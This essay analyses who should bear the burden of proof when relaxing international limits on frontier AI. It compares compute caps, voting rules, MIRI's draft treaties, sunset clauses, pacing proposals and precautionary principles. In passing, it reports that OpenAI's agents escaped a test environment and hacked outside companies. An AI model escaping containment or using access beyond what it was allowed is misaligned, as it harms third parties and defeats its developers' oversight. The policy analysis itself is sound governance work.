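# The Burden of Proof for Lifting International Restrictions on AI

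## What would be lifted, and what a burden of proof decides

An international restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement among states to limit how far, how fast or by what methods they and their companies develop AI systems. In early December 2026, no binding limit of this kind appears to be in force for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. If states do adopt one, someone will later have to decide whether to relax it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

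A treaty could require a state or developer that wants to loosen or end a restriction to show that development is safe, or it could require a state or body that wants to keep the restriction to justify it again every few years. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When it is unclear, the restriction stays in place under the first rule and lapses under the second. For systems more capable than today's, the evidence will probably be unclear for a long time.

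### What a restriction could cover

The most sweeping proposal is a ban on superintelligence, usually understood as AI that would far outperform every human at nearly every mental task. Nobody can test whether a system meets that definition until someone has built it, so inspectors would need a proxy that they can observe before or during training.

The usual stand-in is computation. A compute cap limits how many floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, a developer may use to train a model. A cap of 10^24 FLOP allows a trillion trillion operations, a total that a thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach in about eleven and a half days. Under a cap of 10^25, the same chips could run for nearly four months. The count is only a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, because better training methods get more out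 of the same computation. A fixed cap therefore becomes looser as methods improve, even if nobody votes to relax it.

States could also limit research, for instance by forbidding experiments in which AI systems design their successors with little human help. These limits are harder to verify than limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect ideas. Lifting a research limit is also hard to undo, since states cannot retract methods that have already been published.

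How a restriction can be relaxed depends on its form. States can raise a cap by a factor of two or ten, watch what happens, and decide the next step. A ban on superintelligence has no obvious halfway point, so a decision to lift it would have to rest on a forecast.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The best-known call for a restriction, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, already includes conditions for lifting that restriction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the statement in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and that people will keep control of the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It has 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came through the campaign group Ekō.

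That wording puts the whole burden on whoever wants to lift the prohibition. If scientists remain divided, it stays. The second condition, public buy-in, goes further, because the public could refuse a technology that every expert thought safe. It reflects a complaint in the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent. The signatories do not say which scientists count, how many can dissent before consensus is lost, or who would certify that the public had agreed. The organisers' own polling, which the blogger thezvi relayed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. A similar poll could serve as evidence of buy-in once someone had settled which countries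 to poll and what share counts as "strong".

The second call came from inside the industry, and it is more modest. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. A week before publication, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for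 safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The employees ask for American support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing frontier development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The employees do not ask for a slowdown now, so their text sets no condition for lifting one. But whoever can slow development can also let it speed up again, so a working pacing system would repeatedly raise the question of who must prove what, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence raises it once.

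Amodei and Altman both announced slowdowns at their own firms in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again without having to prove anything to anyone. An agreement between states is different, because each state has given something up in return for the others' restraint.

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Washington that month, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, the two governments established a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"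 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not refer to the much narrower category of AI that the Statement's signatories want to prohibit.

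The next exchange was due in November. Before then, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a plan to share methods of testing models and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The plan included no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) pointed out.

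Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

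US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most definite result on 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders were due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami (AsiaOne, 2026). Eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

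None of this creates a restriction on development that could later be lifted. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. That rivalry is a reason to agree early on how restrictions would be lifted. A state may refuse to sign if it fears a permanent cap or expects its rival to argue its way out within a year.

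### The parts of a burden of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to gather and present evidence. If a customer slips in a shop and sues, she must offer some evidence that the floor was wet and that the shop was at fault. If she offers none, the judge can end the case without hearing from the shop. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. If the customer's witness and the shop's witness contradict each other and the judge finds them equally believable, the customer loses, because she had to convince the judge and did not.

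The two duties can fall on different sides. In an English criminal trial, a defendant who claims self-defence must usually point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove that the defendant did not act in self-defence. A treaty could divide the duties in the same way. Because developers hold the models, training records and test results, the treaty might require them to hand over this material, while whoever wants to keep the restriction would have to persuade the members that it should stay.

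A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. A claimant in an ordinary civil case needs to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths. The civil jury heard some new evidence, but it also applied a lower standard of proof.

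Courts also use presumptions, meaning that they treat something as true until someone presents evidence against it. In many common-law countries, if a person has been missing for seven years and those who would expect to hear from him have heard nothing, a court will presume that he is dead. His family doesn't have to find a body, and anyone who says he is alive must present evidence. An AI treaty might include a presumption that any model above a certain size is dangerous, or that a model is safe if it closely resembles one already in use. Either presumption would settle many cases without argument.

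The default outcome is what happens if the deciding body does nothing or cannot agree. When the US Supreme Court divides four to four, it leaves the lower court's judgment in place without deciding which side had the better argument. In 2016, a tie in *United States v. Texas* left in place an order that blocked President Obama's programme to shield some immigrants from deportation.

The default outcome is different from the burden of persuasion, though the two are easy to confuse, and for treaties the difference is large. A judge who is trying to reach the right answer uses the burden of persuasion to decide when still in doubt. The delegates of forty governments may have no doubts and still deadlock because their interests differ. Suppose a treaty requires members who want to keep a cap to justify it, but also continues the cap until two-thirds of the members vote to raise it. Just over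 a third of the members can then keep the cap without justifying it.

### Two answers and two errors

The two simplest rules for who must prove what are opposites. Under one, members lift a restriction only when there is proof of safety, as the Statement on Superintelligence proposes. Under the other, known as a sunset clause, a restriction lapses unless members renew it.

Those who want proof of safety can point out that the developer knows its own systems best and gains most from permission to continue. They often also appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of principles on acting against serious harm before its existence or size is scientifically certain. Those who prefer to let restrictions lapse can reply that nobody can prove the absence of every danger, so a demand for proof may amount to a permanent ban. They can add that states base a restriction on the evidence available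 when they adopt it, and that evidence becomes outdated.

Each answer guards against a different mistake. Mistaken lifting means ending a restriction when development is in fact dangerous, and mistaken retention means keeping one when development is in fact safe enough. Mistaken lifting could be catastrophic, and states may be unable to withdraw a dangerous model once it spreads. Mistaken retention deprives people of benefits, for example by delaying a medicine for years. This harm is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt model would have saved.

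No rule removes both errors when the evidence is unclear. Suppose there are a hundred requests to relax a restriction, all with inconclusive evidence, and that development would be dangerous in ten cases and safe enough in ninety. A rule that requires proof of safety would keep the restriction in all hundred cases, ninety of them mistakenly. A rule under which restrictions lapse would lift it in all hundred, ten of them mistakenly. The second rule makes far fewer errors, but it is much worse if even one of its ten is a disaster on the scale that the signatories of the Statement fear. Choosing between the rules therefore requires some view of how bad each error is, as well as a count of the errors.

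### One request, two results

Suppose a group of states has agreed to a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, and one of them asks to raise it to 10^25. That state submits test results showing no alarming behavior in models trained just below the current cap. The members' appointed reviewers accept that the tests were sound, but disagree about how much the results reveal about a model trained with ten times as much compute. They report that they cannot tell whether development up to 10^25 would be safe enough.

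| What the evidence shows | Lift only on proof of safety | Lapse unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Development up to 10^25 is safe enough | Cap rises to 10^25 | Cap rises to 10^25 |
| Development up to 10^25 is dangerous | Cap stays at 10^24 | Cap stays at 10^24 |
| Inconclusive | Cap stays at 10^24 | Cap rises to 10^25 |

The state, the tests and the reviewers' report are the same in both columns. Only the last row differs: developers in one column may train with ten times as much computation as those in the other.

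The right-hand column assumes that when the lower cap lapses, the higher one replaces it. A real treaty would have to spell this out, because a sunset clause alone would leave no cap at all. Supporters of the restrictions would then have to defend the whole regime at every expiry date, even though the disagreement was only about whether to move from the lower cap to the higher one.

The stricter the standard of proof, the more cases land in that last row, where the outcome depends on which side bears the burden. Suppose the reviewers could estimate the probability that development up to 10^25 was safe enough, and put it at 70%. If the side bearing the burden only has to show that its view is more likely than not, the cap rises under both rules, because the side seeking relaxation can prove safety to that standard and the side defending the restriction cannot prove danger. The burden would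 decide the outcome only if the estimate were exactly 50%. If the standard is 95% instead, the two rules give opposite results for every estimate of safety between 5% and 95%.

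## How proposed AI agreements place the burden

A treaty's default outcome and voting rule can place the burden of proof even if the text never mentions proof. Published proposals for limiting AI differ a good deal in where they place the burden, and some place it on different sides in different clauses.

### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

One of the most detailed texts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and creates an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. A 15-member Executive Council oversees the agency. The five permanent members of the UN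 Security Council each have a seat but no veto, and the other ten seats are filled by election. The drafters say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses, so it would be unfair to read too much into the exact wording, but the defaults they chose are still instructive.

The first is a presumption, in the draft's definitions, that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without the agency's permission is trying to build superintelligence. A later article allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy AI hardware when they have credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence. A foreign laboratory's aim would be hard to prove, but with the presumption a state needs credible evidence only of the oversized training run. The clause has no provision for rebuttal, so a laboratory that trained a huge model to forecast the weather could not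 clear itself by explaining what the model was for.

Under one proposed agreement, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from the agreement's agency. The government concerned would have to report each run in advance, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If it did not give enough access, the agency could refuse the run. The burden of production would therefore fall on the side that wants to train.

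If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. However, the agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, and it can do so as often as it likes. A government can appeal against excessive delay, but the run cannot start until the appeal succeeds. The 30-day rule therefore helps the developer only if the agency fails to give notice. If monitoring later reveals worrying behavior, the agency can also pause the run, and the developer then needs the agency to find that it is safe to continue.

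Under the draft's rules on chip monitoring, the owner of certain AI hardware must switch it off if the agency judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what the hardware is doing.

In an emergency, the burden shifts to those who want tighter limits. The agency's head, the Director-General, can change the compute cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, much like a small sunset clause. In practice the power would mostly be used to tighten limits, so supporters of a tighter limit would have a month to find a majority.

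For an ordinary change to the cap, the agency's technical staff make a proposal through the Director-General. The Council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Anyone who wants to raise the cap must therefore persuade the Director-General before the Council can vote, and replacing a Director-General who refuses takes two-thirds of the Council. Once a proposal reaches the Council, eight votes out of fifteen are enough to pass it. The agency's tests of permitted models are supposed to inform the decision, but the Council can raise the cap regardless of the results.

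The draft is stricter about exemptions. A single medical project may exceed the cap only if two-thirds of the Council agree and the Director-General considers the project safe. Raising the cap for everybody is therefore easier than exempting one project. This looks like an oversight, and real negotiators would probably catch it.

The ban on superintelligence is much harder to change than the cap. Any revision of the treaty's purposes or voting procedures is an amendment, which a single party can block. If the Council recommends an amendment, a party that doesn't object within 90 days is counted as consenting, but one objection still blocks it. The treaty has unlimited duration. Under its review clause, members hold a conference every three years to assess how the treaty is working, and if they disagree, all of its provisions stay in force.

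A state also cannot easily escape the restrictions by withdrawing. It must give 12 months' notice and use that time to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it withdraws, other states may still take action against it if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

### One request under two voting rules

Four MIRI researchers proposed a different structure two months after the book came out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) keeps the cap of 10^24 FLOP but replaces the 15-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so a proposed change fails without it, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. The researchers argue that power over the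 agreement should reflect which countries matter most in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent.

The earlier example shows the effect of the voting rule. A state asks to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and the reviewers cannot tell whether that would be safe enough. Suppose nine members of a 15-member council favour the higher cap and six oppose it.

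| Voting rule | Cap stays unless members vote to raise it | Cap rises unless members vote to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Cap rises to 10^25 | Cap rises to 10^25 |
| Unanimity | Cap stays at 10^24 | Cap rises to 10^25 |

Under majority rule, the default outcome makes no difference here, because nine members outvote six however the question is worded. It would matter only if the vote were tied or too few members turned up. Under unanimity, the default stands, because neither side can get all fifteen votes. Disputes over which side should bear the burden are therefore mostly about the default when the voting rule is demanding, and otherwise mostly about who sits on the council.

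With only two members, consensus lets either one block any relaxation. If Washington wants the higher cap and Beijing does not, the cap stays, however good the evidence. Beijing does not have to say whether it doubts the evidence or fears that American companies would gain more. The same rule makes tightening difficult. In this version too, the Director-General can change the cap in an emergency, but either government can let the change lapse after 30 days.

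Under majority voting, a minority of the council can raise the cap, because abstainers do not normally count as "voting" under such clauses. Suppose six members of the larger council take the reviewers' report seriously and abstain because they are unsure. If the rest split five to four in favour, the cap rises on the votes of a third of the council. Unlike a judge, a delegate who is in doubt can abstain rather than decide. A treaty could correct this by requiring eight votes in favour regardless of abstentions, or by instructing members to vote against a higher cap unless they are satisfied that it is safe.

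### Is there an exit?

Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest that by then, research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, might need to have a record of success over several years. There might also need to be an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project proceeding with due caution. World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

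These conditions put the burden on whoever wants to relax the cap, and the standard is high. But the researchers only suggest them and leave the details open. The Council's voting rule does not mention the conditions, so the two governments could lift the cap before any are met, or one government could keep it after all are met.

Whether that amounts to an exit plan is disputed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, complains that the mechanism for weakening or ending such agreements has received little attention, and reports that some people see the lack of consensus on this mechanism as a barrier to reaching an agreement. A defender of the MIRI draft could reply that its preamble opposes superintelligence only "under present conditions", that the agency's tests feed into revisions of the cap, and that a bare majority can raise the cap. These are real ways to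 relax the cap, but the ban on superintelligence has neither an end date nor a test for ending it. The critics have the stronger case on the book's version. The 2025 paper goes further by naming conditions, though someone would still have to decide who certifies that they have been met.

How much this matters depends on how likely a halt is to continue after the reasons for it are gone. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) considers the risk of an extremely long halt low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) disagrees, arguing that an investment boom drives current progress, that a pause would end the boom, and that frightened investors would be slow to return. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) likewise calls it a blunder to halt and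 then resume from a worse position. All three discuss pauses in general. The point about investment is a useful warning that formally lifting a restriction may not restart what it stopped. It is weaker as an argument that development would never resume, since computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, as wolajacy accepts.

### An agreement that expires

Finke proposes nearly the opposite default, in which a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation works out the conditions under which states could safely relax the cap. These conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on these conditions by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state can leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary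 events justify it.

In year five, those who want to keep the restrictions carry the burden. They need the other parties to accept either conditions for lifting the cap or an extension, and if they get neither, the agreement ends. This gives a government that wants the cap gone a reason to find fault with any conditions proposed. Finke recognises that unanimity may be too much to expect and suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. If the parties do accept conditions, the burden shifts to those who want the cap lifted, since it would presumably stay until someone showed that the world had met the conditions.

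There is little precedent for writing exit conditions into a treaty. Finke examined eight treaty regimes on arms and the environment, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Some treaties have long fixed terms, such as the 15 years of the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and others, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no end date. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to a later agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke reverses the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

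Finke also grades seven kinds of condition on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the actual risk, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell whether it has been met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to states and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
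|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

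These are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. The "medium" accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems generous, given Finke's own warnings that opponents of relaxation could stage incidents and that a good record under the cap may reveal little about development without it. The overall pattern is more persuasive, since no condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A calendar date is easy to check but does not measure danger. The parties care about preparedness, meaning safety research together with society's ability to cope, but that is harder to check.

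Finke thinks accuracy should matter most. Yet the recommended plan combines a time limit, which scores low on accuracy, with conditions specified later, whose accuracy nobody can grade yet. That is defensible if nobody can write good conditions today, but it means states would sign the agreement without knowing what they or their rivals would later have to prove.

### Treaties and speed limits that respond to risk

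Under the proposals so far, restrictions come first and safety assessments follow. *International agreements on AI safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, under which development above a compute threshold could continue subject to strict oversight. Developers would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development, but only if it found an unacceptable risk. The natural reading is that training would continue if the institutes could not tell whether the risk was acceptable. After a pause, the developer would presumably have to show that the risk had become acceptable, so the burden would be heavier than before.

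Proposals by Anthropic's Dario Amodei mix the two approaches. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Under that definition, a company has to satisfy the evaluators before it moves on. The evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

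The sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out in November and outlines possible legislation. It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main provisions. The burden differs from one to the next:

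- The government could block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, after a well-defined administrative process. Here the government has to establish the risk.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Here the company has to show the improvements.
- Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed. Here nobody has to show anything, because the wait simply runs out.

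The last of these, the speed limit, favours the developer by default. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, but an agency worried by inconclusive evidence would have to do so before the deadline. The passage that Lifland quotes includes no way to shorten the wait, whatever a company demonstrates. Under the capability thresholds, by contrast, a company that could not demonstrate matching safety gains would remain blocked on day 91.

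Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones, and it has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic itself will decide whether it has made enough progress on safety and security by then, and will extend the delay if it has not, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

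Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days inadequate almost beyond words. Lifland is kinder, but his figures support the complaint. In the model he uses, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks, and Anthropic's postponed training run delays it by two or three days. He would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, partly because contested judgments about risk seem unavoidable given the current state of the science.

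OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a further rule, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. This puts the burden on the developer, as the Statement on Superintelligence does, but divides the proof into stages. States could adapt the rule for a treaty if they agreed on the milestones and on someone other than the developer to judge them. That work has barely begun, and Leicht observes that nobody yet knows how pacing would operate in practice.

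### Why a fixed cap does not give a fixed default

Under both MIRI councils, the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP if the members cannot agree. This default favours restriction only if 10^24 FLOP continues to produce the same kind of AI.

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has historically fallen, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer who keeps to the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP can train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, when the treaty began. If the requirement fell by a factor of six each year, the five-year factor would be 7,776.

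DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap. At the threefold rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the cap after about 15 months.

A deadlock therefore loosens the restriction over time. Suppose the council refuses to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. At the threefold rate, better methods deliver the same tenfold increase in about two years and one month without a vote, so those who wanted the higher cap need only wait. Those who want to hold capabilities where they were must cut the cap by two-thirds every year. Each cut needs a majority under the book's version, or the consent of both Washington and Beijing under the 2025 paper's. Under the paper's version, either government could use the veto meant to protect the restriction to block the cuts needed to maintain it.

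Repeated cuts would also push the cap below the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, under which developers can train without telling anyone. A cap that stayed equivalent to 10^24 FLOP today would cross that threshold after a little more than four years. Finke's agreement would reach its first deadline after five years, when an unchanged cap would be 243 times looser in effect. Finke acknowledges that limiting compute does not stop progress from better data and algorithms.

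The threefold figure is an average from a period in which companies were free to run ever larger experiments, and a cap might slow the discovery of new methods by making such experiments illegal. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, produced a saving of about sevenfold. A limit on pretraining loss would avoid part of the problem, because it applies to the result of pretraining and so does not loosen as pretraining becomes more efficient. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

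MIRI would restrict the research as well. The book's draft covers work that would make frontier models more capable or AI development more efficient, and its agency would classify each activity as banned or subject to monitoring. The 2025 paper adds that training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. If these rules stopped progress in methods completely, 10^24 FLOP would produce the same capability in year five as in year one, and a deadlock would keep the restriction equally strict. If they slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, what the cap permits would grow about 2.5-fold over five years.

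The default for the whole treaty would then depend on how well inspectors can detect forbidden research and on where the agency draws the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. Under the book's draft, the Council can move that boundary by the same majority that changes the cap. A government that lacked the votes to raise the cap tenfold could instead ask for permission to use a training method that is ten times as efficient, with much the same result.

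## The precautionary principle and its critics

People who want inconclusive evidence to count in favour of a restriction usually appeal to the precautionary principle. Environmental agreements contain many versions of it, most of which concern when governments should adopt a restriction. Few specify who must prove what when someone later wants to lift one.

### Which versions move the burden

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as that the measure costs too much or the threat is far-fetched.

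Other versions treat an uncertain threat as a reason to act. In the philosopher David Resnik's version, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. This is more demanding than Principle 15, but it leaves open which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

The Wingspread Statement says that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists agreed on it in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where they met at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) argues that existing methods of assessing risk gave new products the benefit of the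 doubt and left victims with the difficult job of proving what had hurt them. Critics often take the statement to demand absolute certainty of safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more sensible reading is that the proponent must prove safety up to some threshold, which someone still has to set.

The American legal scholar Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, sorted versions of the precautionary principle into four types. The right-hand column of the table below applies each to the earlier request to raise a compute cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, when reviewers cannot tell whether the increase would be safe enough.

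| Version | Rule | Result for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation | Members may keep the cap or raise it |
| Margin of safety | Regulators hold an activity well below the level at which anyone has seen or predicted harm | If reviewers predict harm at 10^25, the cap stays well below that |
| Best available technology | Operators must use the best available safeguards unless they show that there is no appreciable risk | Training up to 10^25 can go ahead with the best safeguards |
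| Prohibitory | Regulators ban the activity unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Cap stays at 10^24 |

Principle 15 belongs in the top row of the table. Only the bottom two versions shift the burden of persuasion to the developer. Under one of them, "best available technology", a developer can train a model without proving it safe, and has to prove safety only to avoid the safeguards. Stewart rejects both versions. He argues that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before they allow a risky activity. The value of learning more could justify keeping a cap for another year while a particular experiment finishes, but not when nobody expects to learn anything by waiting.

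Whether a rule reverses the burden of proof depends on where the burden starts. In most regulation, the activity is already legal and the government has to make a case for restricting it, so the Wingspread rule is a reversal. Once a cap is in force, whoever wants a change is ordinarily expected to argue for it, so the burden already falls on the state that wants the cap raised. Inertia then gives supporters of the cap the same advantage that the Wingspread participants wanted to secure through a principle. But inertia doesn't justify the cap, and a state that has waited ten years for a higher one is entitled to ask why it should stay where it is.

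Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration gives supporters of a cap on AI less help than they might expect. It concerns postponing measures, so it does not directly address lifting a cap already in force. It also covers only cost-effective measures. A cap that was cost-effective when the members agreed to it might later hold back a whole generation of useful models, and its supporters would then have to argue that it was still cost-effective.

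### Do the reasons survive when a state is asking?

Advocates of the Wingspread rule argue that the developer holds the information, creates the risk and profits from it, and that the harm may be irreversible. They usually have in mind a company that wants to sell a new chemical, which is in a different position from a government that wants to relax a treaty.

Judge Christopher Weeramantry made the argument from information in his dissent from the International Court of Justice's (1995) order on French nuclear tests. He wrote that a country that fears environmental damage may be unable to prove it because the party causing the threat has most of the evidence. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) gives an example from American law as it then stood. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable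 risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Manufacturers had no general duty to assess their products, so basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals used in things like cookware and toys, which made those chemicals harder to restrict.

A state that asks for a higher compute cap may know very little. Suppose Brazil asks because its hospitals want better diagnostic models, and the United States objects. The American government can consult several frontier companies, while Brazil has none. The treaty's agency might also hold the developers' training code and test results, as it would under the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the cap has worked, nobody has data on models above it. The argument from information is therefore a good argument for requiring whoever has the evidence to produce it (the burden of production), including a government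 that opposes relaxation. It does not settle what the members should do if they have seen all the evidence and still cannot decide.

A related argument about incentives does bear on persuasion. A developer is better off not looking for problems if doubt leads to a higher cap, but has a reason to pay for safety research if doubt keeps the cap where it is. This seems right, but the second rule gives a government that wants to keep the cap no reason to pay for research that might resolve the doubt.

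The argument that risk creators should justify the risks they impose is partly moral, and Sachs presents it as an obligation on anyone who markets a potentially hazardous product. It applies well to a laboratory that wants an exemption for one large training run. But a higher cap lets developers in every member state train larger models, including those in states that voted against it. The state that requested the higher cap would be responsible for the permission but for only part of the risk. It is also hard to base a general rule on who profits, because some of the gain would go to companies and some to patients around the world, and a restriction has beneficiaries too, such as incumbents whose lead it protects.

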